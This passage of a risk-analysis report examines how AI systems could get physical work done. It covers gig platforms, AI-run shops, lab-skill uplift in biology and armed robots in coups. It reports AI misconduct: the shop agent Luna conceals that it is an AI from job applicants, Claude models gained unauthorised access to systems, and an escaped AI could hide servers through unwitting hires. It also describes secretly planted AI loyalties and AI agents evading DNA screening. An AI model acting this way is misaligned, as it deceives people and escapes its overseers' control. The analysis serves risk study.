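The median advert offered $25 and drew 29 applications. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page, as an advert asked, and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing.

Three months later, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 981 adverts, nearly all on RentAHuman, of which 531 were already cancelled. Two rival sites were almost empty. After YeckehZaare excluded promotions and other adverts that asked for no work, 779 tasks remained, about half of which involved physical action. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot. Three-quarters of those 72 tasks were physical, compared with 45% of the tasks labelled as posted by a human.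 This would be expected if AI agents hire people mainly for physical work, but the 72 adverts came from only 20 display names, and nobody had verified the labels.

*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, said in October that people who run or use agents post most of the adverts. The article describes two jobs that people completed. In Budapest, a person earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", although the idea and the money came from a Hungarian artist. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, even though the advert gave no reason for the task.

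### AI managers with human staff

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has let AI agents run whole businesses with human employees. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural, advertised for staff and interviewed them by phone, sometimes offering a job after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, on the grounds that volunteering this would put off good candidates.

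A second agent, Mona, is built on Google's Gemini and runs a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. When the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, screened CVs and interviewed candidates by phone (Fortune, 2026). It sends the baristas instructions through Slack. Both agents therefore got much physical work done without a body.

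The AI Mona did not run its Stockholm café well. In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days it ordered bread so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often cost as much as the day's takings or more.

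Luna lost the staff rota the day after opening and had to email every employee to ask who could come in. When two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop could not take their money because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

Luna also had a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged more training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

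Most of these mistakes come from poor memory. Andon Labs blames Mona's duplicate orders on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The losses are weak evidence about what AI managers will be able to do in a few years, because stronger models than these two were available by late 2026 and better record-keeping might fix much of the problem.

It is harder to tell how much the staff relied on the company behind the AI. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease and formally employs its workers on guaranteed pay. Luna claimed to have signed the lease itself, although signing legally required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Some of the shop's workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting" even though they had a human employer, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Nobody has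 tested how many people would take a steady job with an AI system that had no company behind it.

### Giving skills to non-experts

An AI system could hire less skilled people if it could supply the knowledge they lack. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested something close to this by giving eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, one day to program two robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams of four, and only one team could use its AI model, Claude.

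The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim online and gave up on the easiest method, and the organisers eventually offered them a hint. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

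With only two teams, one unusually good programmer could have produced much of the difference between them. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool. Anthropic expects a smaller gap among people less used to AI.

In a follow-up to Project Fetch ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the robot to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, with no team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes on average to complete the four tasks that both teams had finished, compared with about three hours for the team with Claude and six hours for the team without. It still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot into position behind the ball but could not correct each push quickly enough as the ball rolled off course. People steering the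 robot with a controller managed this after some practice.

For this kind of work, the human share had shrunk from a day of programming to plugging in a cable and approving commands, but AI models are especially good at programming. Neither experiment tested whether AI advice improves people's manual skills. A person who hears perfect welding instructions through an earpiece still has to learn to hold the torch steady. Forethought's tenfold estimate for AI-directed labour depends partly on AI advice improving such skills.

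### Jobs whose purpose the worker cannot see

Hired people can already do many things that robots cannot. In 2026, robots could still barely assemble a flat-pack table, but people were already offering furniture assembly for hire on TaskRabbit when GPT-4 used the site in 2023. The page it used listed furniture assembly first, followed by help with moving, mounting things on walls, cleaning, deliveries and small repairs.

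An AI system could also divide a job so that each worker sees only a harmless part of it. On RentAHuman, workers see a description of the task but not its purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar found seven adverts from one automated service that asked people to phone a public library and report the answers to a web address, where software collected them. Another advert, posted through an agent's account, asked for someone to deliver a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. Both tasks may have been innocent, and a human may have been behind either. A worker could not have found out whether the poster was human, because the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 adverts, including every one that arrived through a software connection.

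Screening adverts catches the crude cases. Seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts in bulk, picked out 52 suspicious adverts with one false alarm. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling those same adverts, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, argues that filters also have to consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. A marketplace can't easily do this if the other steps take place on a different site, or if the AI system hires an ordinary courier for them.

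When a job is divided, though, somebody has to put the parts together, and that person may well recognise the result. Each handover is another chance for a part to arrive late, broken or wrong. The agents in San Francisco and Stockholm struggled to keep track of even bread and staff rotas.

### Trust, secrecy and scale

An AI system that cannot visit a site has to judge the work from evidence the worker sends. On RentAHuman, 37% of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample asked for photos and 31% for proof of identity. Skilled work is harder to buy from strangers than errands are, because a photo can prove that somebody held up a sign in Budapest but not that a weld is sound or that a technician tightened every bolt in a pump. AI employers have also been easy to fool. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, customers talked a shopkeeping agent into selling them metal cubes at a loss.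 A later version made more money but, according to The Next Web, remained naive about imposters.

The same proof makes secrecy difficult. A marketplace that holds the payment until the job is done also has a record of the advert, the payment details and whatever the worker uploaded. Some adverts offer cryptocurrency, which can hide who is paying, but the worker still has the messages and remembers the address.

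Secrecy also gets harder as the number of workers grows. Suppose each worker independently has a 1% chance of noticing something wrong and giving the police a useful report. A plan with ten workers would go unreported about 90% of the time, and a plan with 300 workers only about 5% of the time. An AI system that needed hundreds of people could not count on all of them staying quiet, though the police might ignore the first report or fail to connect it with others.

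People can also refuse, although the evidence so far suggests that many will accept dubious jobs. An advert for opening email accounts in bulk, a common preparation for fraud, drew 87 applications, and a request for help with one-time security codes drew 79. These are small online offences with no visible victim. None of the studies tested whether people would do work that was obviously dangerous to others, and it would be surprising if they were as willing.

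Wages limit how many people an AI system could hire. At $40,000 a year each, the thousand unskilled workers in Cotra's example would cost $40 million a year, which a successful AI business could afford. Thirty million workers would cost $1.2 trillion a year. An AI system could hardly recruit that many people through job adverts, but it wouldn't have to if it controlled the companies and governments that already employ them. In *AI 2027*, the systems get their workers in roughly this way, with official approval, and the workers have no reason to think they are doing anything wrong.

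### Machines that are already online

An intruder who gained control of networked machines, such as pumps, electronic locks or vehicles, could switch them on or off or redirect the vehicles without needing a new robot. The intruder could be an AI system, since Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems belonging to others. The Project Fetch follow-up suggests that a model could also quickly learn to use an unfamiliar machine, though a person made the physical connection in that test.

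Each networked machine does only one kind of work, and its owners can often disconnect it or switch it to manual control. These machines are therefore much better suited to causing disruption than to keeping an economy running.

### What hired people could supply today

The table gives rough judgements for late 2026 about an AI system that has money, email and a phone line, but not the open support of a company or government.

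| Step | Could hired people do it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting parcels, taking photos, visiting a site | Yes | Records of the payment and the visit |
| Renting a building or buying equipment | Probably, through a person who signs | Finding a signatory who asks few questions |
| Assembling ordinary equipment from instructions | Probably, in small numbers | Checking the work from a distance |
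| Plugging in and restarting computers | Yes for a few machines, not for a large data centre | Access and specialist skill |
| Repairing industrial machinery | Only through firms that employ technicians | Skill, and proof that the repair was good |
| Knowingly attacking people | Unknown, and no study has tested it | Refusal and reports to the police |
| Running power stations and chip factories for years | No, unless the AI system controls their employers | The number of skilled people |

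Hired people could help with a takeover mostly in its early steps. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control could probably hire people to house and maintain a few servers while they believed they were working for an ordinary client. Defending those servers once the authorities were looking for them would be far harder, because the landlord and the technician could hand them over.

A person misusing AI gains less from hired help than an AI system does, because that person can already do physical work and may have friends who can help. The main gains are distance, because somebody else visits the site or receives the parcel, and time, because an AI agent writes the adverts and answers applicants. This helps a lone attacker more than an organised group that already has loyal members. The lone attacker's hardest problem is still any step that requires both skill and secrecy, because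 a skilled stranger is the person most likely to understand what the job is for.

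## Biological misuse and the skill of laboratory work

Making a biological weapon does not require better robots, because people can already do the laboratory work by hand. But few people have the necessary skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate that in 2022 about 30,000 people worldwide could follow even basic instructions for assembling a virus. Biosecurity specialists have often counted on this scarcity to limit misuse. AI could weaken that protection by helping unskilled people do the work well enough themselves, or by giving them access to automated laboratories.

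### What written instructions leave out

Laboratory work, like running a chip factory, depends heavily on tacit knowledge. A published method usually omits small things that the researchers do without thinking. When an experiment fails, a beginner can seldom tell from the result which one went wrong.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, had money, laboratories and a trained biologist, Seiichi Endo, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that Endo might have succeeded with an AI assistant that gave tailored instructions and helped with troubleshooting.

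Such an assistant would help with some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. According to the 2023 paper, AI would probably do little for muscle memory, such as the feel of using a pipette to measure small amounts of liquid. But people can explain some of what they haven't written down, such as their laboratory's adjustments to a published method, when somebody asks. Other knowledge is spread among specialists in different fields, and a model trained on text from many fields could bring it together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI systems can now troubleshoot by live video and audio, which might help a little with hand skills too.

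SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, thinks people have overrated the whole barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, estimates how long different laboratory skills take to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with a supervisor, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written method in order and on time | Weeks to months |
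| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a method to other equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Some argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills that many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living things.

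These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret, because most of those students had teachers, a working laboratory and a legitimate reason to buy supplies. Outsiders also cannot easily check how much skill the simplest route requires, since publishing the details would be dangerous.

### A trial with 153 beginners

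The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Earlier hands-on trials had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

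Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no teaching. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Only nine did, four with AI and five without.

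| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measured small amounts of liquid accurately | 78% | 82% |
| Kept cells alive and growing | 55% | 69% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few completions, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the forecasters they consulted expected 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

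Combining the results of all the tasks, an analysis the researchers chose after the trial, gives a more precise estimate and suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached that stage. The AI group also succeeded in the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. AI advice therefore probably helped somewhat, but it did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

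The results partly support both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. About four in five people learned to measure liquids accurately, and more than half of those without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be much harder. Yet more than 90% of people in both groups failed to complete the core tasks.

Success was also concentrated among a few people. In the internet-only group, 14 people completed one of the two harder core tasks and nine completed the other. If success on the two tasks were unrelated, fewer than two people would be expected to complete both, but five did. The average beginner's results therefore understate the danger, because a few unusually able or persistent people can complete tasks that most beginners cannot.

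The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory, stocked the materials and switched off the safety filters on the AI models, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. In other ways the trial was harder. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study between sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could practise for years.

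### Wrong advice and clumsy hands

Some participants in the trial chose an approach that could not work, so they never reached the steps where hand skills mattered. Their failures are not evidence that hand skills were still a strong barrier, though many people interpreted the trial that way.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the harder core tasks, which began with design choices that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as making the main choice correctly, but the notebooks showed that many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a workable approach in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on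 part may therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

This greatly affects how much better advice might help. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had used a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, without any improvement in manual skill. That would be 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the group without AI. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the people who chose a workable approach may also have been the more careful workers.

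Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly worded questions. The team expects that a trial with newer models could find a larger effect. This is reasonable for work done at a computer but less certain for the rest, since both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video shows how a person's hands should move, which is hard to convey in a written answer.

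### Test scores and results at the bench

Before the trial, AI models had done very well on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3, one of the models participants used, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). If such scores translated directly into practical skill, the AI group should have done far better than the other group.

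One likely reason it did not is that an expert writes the test question and includes the details that matter. A beginner at the bench may not notice those details, know the words for them or recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the models. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

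The evidence from real experiments is also messier than the evidence in tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing tests often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

Models have improved a good deal since the trial. Most of the work in it used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks. In April 2026, SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52% on its virology troubleshooting test, higher than every expert who had taken it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives that model's scores on the same test and three others.

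| Written test | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct | Expert benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Finding errors in published methods | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Finding errors in experts' unpublished methods | 48% | 63% | 36% |

The expert benchmark is the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, except on the multiple-choice test, where it is the score of the experts' most common answers. Astra clearly beats the benchmark on two tests and falls short on one. On tacit knowledge, it beats the benchmark only if every refusal counts as a correct answer. Counting refusals as correct is a sensible precaution when judging danger, but a model that refuses a question might not have known the answer.

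These tests may also be becoming less useful. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer help distinguish between models, and that recent gains have come mostly on difficult questions that may be more relevant to real risks.

Choosing what to do next in a real project remains much harder for AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that working laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked for the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their answers, so the models often had the knowledge but failed to apply it. A beginner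 could not supply such hints, though a skilled user could.

### What the companies concluded in 2026

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "High" in biology, which it defines as the ability to give beginners meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The rating is a precaution based largely on the written tests, and OpenAI says further laboratory trials might change it. Astra did not reach the next level, "Critical", which covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completing the whole process without people.

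In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 offered limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though the company was uncertain. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Anthropic's strongest models, so the two companies' conclusions do not necessarily conflict.

AI may help people who have some training sooner than it helps beginners. A biologist from a neighbouring field already has the manual skills and can tell when an answer looks wrong, so they are missing mostly knowledge, which AI supplies well. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model gave experts meaningful help with tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, although the help still depended on their judgement. There are far fewer trained people than beginners, but each needs much less help.

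Even legitimate scientists, who use AI a great deal, still get less help from it in the laboratory than at their desks, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

### Laboratories where machines do the handling

A person without laboratory skill could also try to avoid doing the experiments themselves. Contract laboratories employ trained staff who do experiments for clients. "Cloud laboratories" let customers run experiments by sending instructions to robots over the internet. AI systems have recently begun to write these instructions and decide which experiments to run.

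One of these projects connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to try to make proteins outside living cells at lower cost and with higher yields. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, covers the paper on the project. Such problems suit automation because the robots can repeat one simple operation with many different mixtures, measure the results and let the model choose the next batch.

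AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, can handle a wider range of requests. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) explains that a user asks for an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents plan it and coordinate the instruments. The system has improved a method of making DNA, and has also stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

Robots can do this work, just as they can plug in connectors on a battery line, because every part is always in the same place. Containers come in standard sizes and sit in known positions, so an arm can follow stored coordinates. Dispensing liquid involves little contact force, and a machine can dispense the same volume thousands of times. The remaining work is largely programming, which AI does well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents have outperformed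 the median human expert on laboratory-automation tasks.

People still do the irregular work. At AutoDNA they built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The skill has therefore moved from the user to the people who built and run the laboratory. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals, which change over time and can go wrong in more ways. Turner points out that the study did not test whether beginners could use the system for dangerous work.

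Using an outside laboratory greatly reduces the skill a customer needs, but it also gives other people a chance to ask questions. Someone who built a private automated laboratory would avoid those questions but would need the skill to set it up and keep it running.

### Checks on orders and customers

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. They can also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. Contract and cloud laboratories can check experiments and customers in the same way, and they have records of what each customer requested.

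A better chatbot may tell an inexperienced attacker what to buy, but it cannot provide what these checks look for, such as a research institute with a history and colleagues who will vouch for the buyer. But the checks work only if nearly all suppliers carry them out, because an attacker needs only one that does not. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory are also becoming more common. Their makers would have to build the checks into the machines or apply them when selling the machines and supplies.

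*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert in tests of getting designs past sequence screening software. The tests took place on computers and do not show that anyone could produce the designs, but they are a good reason to keep updating the software and not to rely on it alone. Identity checks are less vulnerable to this ability, although a person could use AI to forge documents.

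Automated laboratories also need checks for biosecurity, which Turner stresses is not the same as operational safety. Software may confirm that an instruction will not spill a liquid or damage an instrument without checking what the experiment could be used for. A technician in a conventional laboratory might notice an odd request, but an automated laboratory has fewer people to notice one, so the system itself needs to include that review.

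### How much delay weak robot hands cause

Weak general manipulation in robots probably does little to delay the first people capable of biological misuse. If an attacker could buy a robot tomorrow that did any laboratory work as well as a trained technician, they would save the time needed to practise. Jia and colleagues estimate that time at weeks to months for the routine skills. A person learning alone might need longer, given how few people completed the core tasks in eight weeks. But a patient person who could learn the work at all would probably save no more than a year or two.

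The laboratory skills that take many years to learn are mostly matters of judgement, such as diagnosing an undocumented failure. Better AI models might supply that judgement but better robot hands would not, so this part of the threat depends more on progress in AI models than on progress in robotics.

Capable robots would have more effect on the number of possible attackers. Many people would never develop the necessary laboratory skills or would give up after a few failures, as most participants in the trial might have done. A robot technician would remove that obstacle for all of them. Until such robots exist, these people need help from someone skilled or access to an automated laboratory.

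The effect of AI advice on the overall danger is harder to estimate. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the same relationship held for smaller improvements, the trial's best estimate of 1.4 would correspond to an increase of about 16%, and its upper limit of 2.6 to an increase of about 50%. These rough figures are based on opinion and describe the AI models of mid-2025. The risk rises more slowly than beginners' success rates partly because an attacker also needs materials, a place to work and the intention to cause harm.

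An AI system acting without a human accomplice would be more limited by weak robot manipulation, since somebody has to stock and repair the machines. It could try to order experiments from a laboratory that already employs people to do this. Its success would depend mainly on how carefully the laboratory checked its customers and their experiments.

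## What armed drones and robots could do for a coup or a small group

Someone who wants to rule a country needs far more helpers than someone who only wants to do harm. In a coup, soldiers have to guard television stations, arrest ministers and face crowds, and they can refuse at any point. Weapons that find and strike targets by themselves could do part of this work, but much of it, such as making arrests, takes more than shooting.

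### The argument about a coup without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could take away soldiers' power to block a coup by refusing to take part. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines that obeyed one person would have no such loyalty. A plotter would not need a whole army of them, since past coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" that kept other forces from intervening.

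Forethought describes four ways to gain control of armed drones and robots. A head of state could insist that the army's AI systems obey them personally. The head of an AI company could plant a secret loyalty in the systems it supplies, which each generation of AI would pass on to the next. A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could seize weapons the army already uses, especially if most of them run similar software. Or a company with fully automated factories could secretly build its own army.

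Only the secret army route requires robots that can build things, because if people had to assemble the weapons, hundreds or thousands of workers could notice the plot and report it. The other three routes use machines the state has already bought, so they depend on what those machines can do once somebody controls them.

Forethought assumes robots that can "fully replace human soldiers" and says the AI it has in mind is much more advanced than today's. Slow progress in robot manipulation would not delay another coup that Forethought describes, because it needs no armed machines. The plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers use and make it tell all of them at once that the coup already has the army's support.

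### Which jobs need hands

The table divides a soldier's work in a coup into separate tasks. The last column gives rough judgements.

| Task | What machines could do by late 2026 | Need for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Drones do it every day, and armed ground robots do it occasionally | Almost none |
| Watching | Drones do it well, if somebody changes the batteries | None in the air |
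| Deterring crowds | Threaten, drop tear gas or shoot | Little for threats, a lot for restrained force |
| Blocking a road or entrance | A robot with a machine gun has done it for weeks | Little, apart from servicing |
| Searching and holding the inside of a building | Very little | High |
| Arresting people | Accept a surrender | High if people hide or resist |
| Supplying a force | Drive the load, but not pack it | High for loading |
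| Repairing machines | Very little | High |

Armed robots can help arrest people without physically handling them, if they comply. In an assault described by the Deccan Herald, remote-controlled robots drove up to a Russian trench and one of them blew itself up. Two soldiers then held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and walked to the Ukrainian lines by themselves. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Ukraine's defence minister credited unmanned systems with more than 100 surrenders in one winter.

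Those soldiers believed they would die if they stayed where they were. A minister in a locked flat might reasonably guess that the plotters want him alive, and a robot could not fetch him unless it could climb the stairs and open the door. Plotters with only drones would have to leave such people free or kill them, and killing them could turn undecided officers against the coup.

Crowds present a similar problem. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, so machines have some options short of killing. But they cannot form a line and push people back, or pull one person off a barricade. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with machines would remove that check. Weak manipulation therefore does not protect crowds, and it could lead to more deaths because it leaves machines with fewer ways to control people without killing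 them.

Engineers can sometimes design robots that do a job without hands. The Kyiv Post describes Ukrainian ground robots that push mines off roads and drag barbed wire away with a hook. This works when people know the obstacle in advance and can fit the right tool.

### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only machines. *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine* (Mak, Matviienko and Lastovyria, 2025) draws on interviews with officers who took part. The brigade rehearsed three times and began moving the machines to their starting points 48 hours before the attack. In an assault that lasted an hour or two, about half a dozen ground robots, some with machine guns and others carrying explosives, attacked together with several kinds of aerial drone.

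People controlled the whole assault. Each of the roughly 30 drones had its own pilot, and the operation used just under 100 soldiers, including planners, supply staff and support staff. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault* quotes a staff officer saying that the planners needed exact routes for the ground robots and fresh terrain data almost every day, because a single rainstorm could change the ground. Even with this planning, one robot got stuck in the mud.

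Only machines took part in the attack at Lyptsi, but infantry rushed in and secured the position as soon as the ground robots had finished.

Nearly everything known about the assault comes from the brigade. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) relied on the brigade's spokesperson. Accounts differ on the assault's size, with CSIS reporting dozens of ground vehicles, several times as many as Mak and colleagues report.

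### Robots that hold and take ground

The best evidence that a robot can hold a position comes from the summer of 2025, when a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun defended a road junction for 45 days with no soldiers beside it. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that its operator sat about 10 kilometres away and fired when aerial drones detected movement in the area.

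The robot also needed a crew, who serviced it every two days about 4 kilometres from the line of contact, according to Charter97 (2026), a Belarusian news site. Each service took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought more batteries. Over 45 days that is about 22 services, so the robot was out of action for at least 4–8% of the time. Two robots taking turns could have avoided these interruptions, but they would have needed twice the servicing.

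Taking ground has proved harder. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a position using only unmanned systems. *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports this as the first such capture, but Mykola Zinkevych, who commands NC13, a unit of armed ground robots, describes an earlier one. *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) quotes him as saying that a robotic assault after the 45-day defence took prisoners and liberated territory.

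Small attacks with drones and robots can work very well. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes operators using three aerial drones and two ground robots to kill a five-man Russian squad hiding in buildings near Dobropillya.

A much larger attack failed in the autumn of 2026, when Ukraine sent 28 ground robots without infantry against Russian positions near Lyman. *Перший в історії штурм виключно роботами* (24 Канал, 2026), a Ukrainian report, cites Russian sources who say that aerial drones stopped the robots. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones defeated the robots, but expects Ukraine to try again because it is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

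Ground robots do not last long at the front in Ukraine. *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that near Kupiansk they now survive three or four missions, compared with 12 to 15 before. One officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions they fail to reach their destination four times out of five. A robot guarding a ministry during a coup would probably do better, because it would have paved roads and perhaps no enemy drones overhead, at least until army units loyal to the government sent drones against it.

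Fighting is also a small part of what Ukraine's ground robots do. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that in one leading brigade, about 95% of their tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. If the brigade's 2% share held across all units, about 500 of those were combat missions.

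Even robots that deliver supplies need people to load them. A reporter for DW watched soldiers near Kupiansk hurriedly load food, fuel and equipment onto robots at midnight while enemy drones circled 5 kilometres away.

NC13 says its robots have replaced 6,000 people on strike missions. Zinkevych gives the example of two robots sent to destroy a dugout, a job that would otherwise take up to eight soldiers. The unit reports more than 400 strikes, but 400 strikes at eight people each would account for only 3,200, so the 6,000 must include something else. That figure also doesn't account for the operators, loaders and mechanics who took over part of the work from further back.

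### The staff behind a thousand drones

Lyptsi gives a rough idea of how many people a machine force needs. It involved a hundred people for 30 drones, or 3.3 people per drone. At that ratio, 1,000 drones would need about 3,300 people. The true ratio may be lower, because Mak and colleagues also mention dozens of surveillance drones. If there were 60 drones in total, the ratio would be about 1.7 people per drone, and 1,000 drones would need about 1,700 people.

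That covers one operation of an hour or two. Keeping 1,000 drones operating day and night would take at least three shifts, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 people, not counting those who build replacements. A large force would probably be more efficient than a first experiment, so these numbers are more likely too high than too low.

Autonomy reduces the number of pilots needed. The table assumes that 30 of the 100 people at Lyptsi were pilots, and its two lower rows are invented for illustration.

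| Staff for one operation with 1,000 drones | Pilots or supervisors | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone, as at Lyptsi | 1,000 | 2,300 | 3,300 |
| One person supervises 20 drones | 50 | 2,300 | 2,350 |
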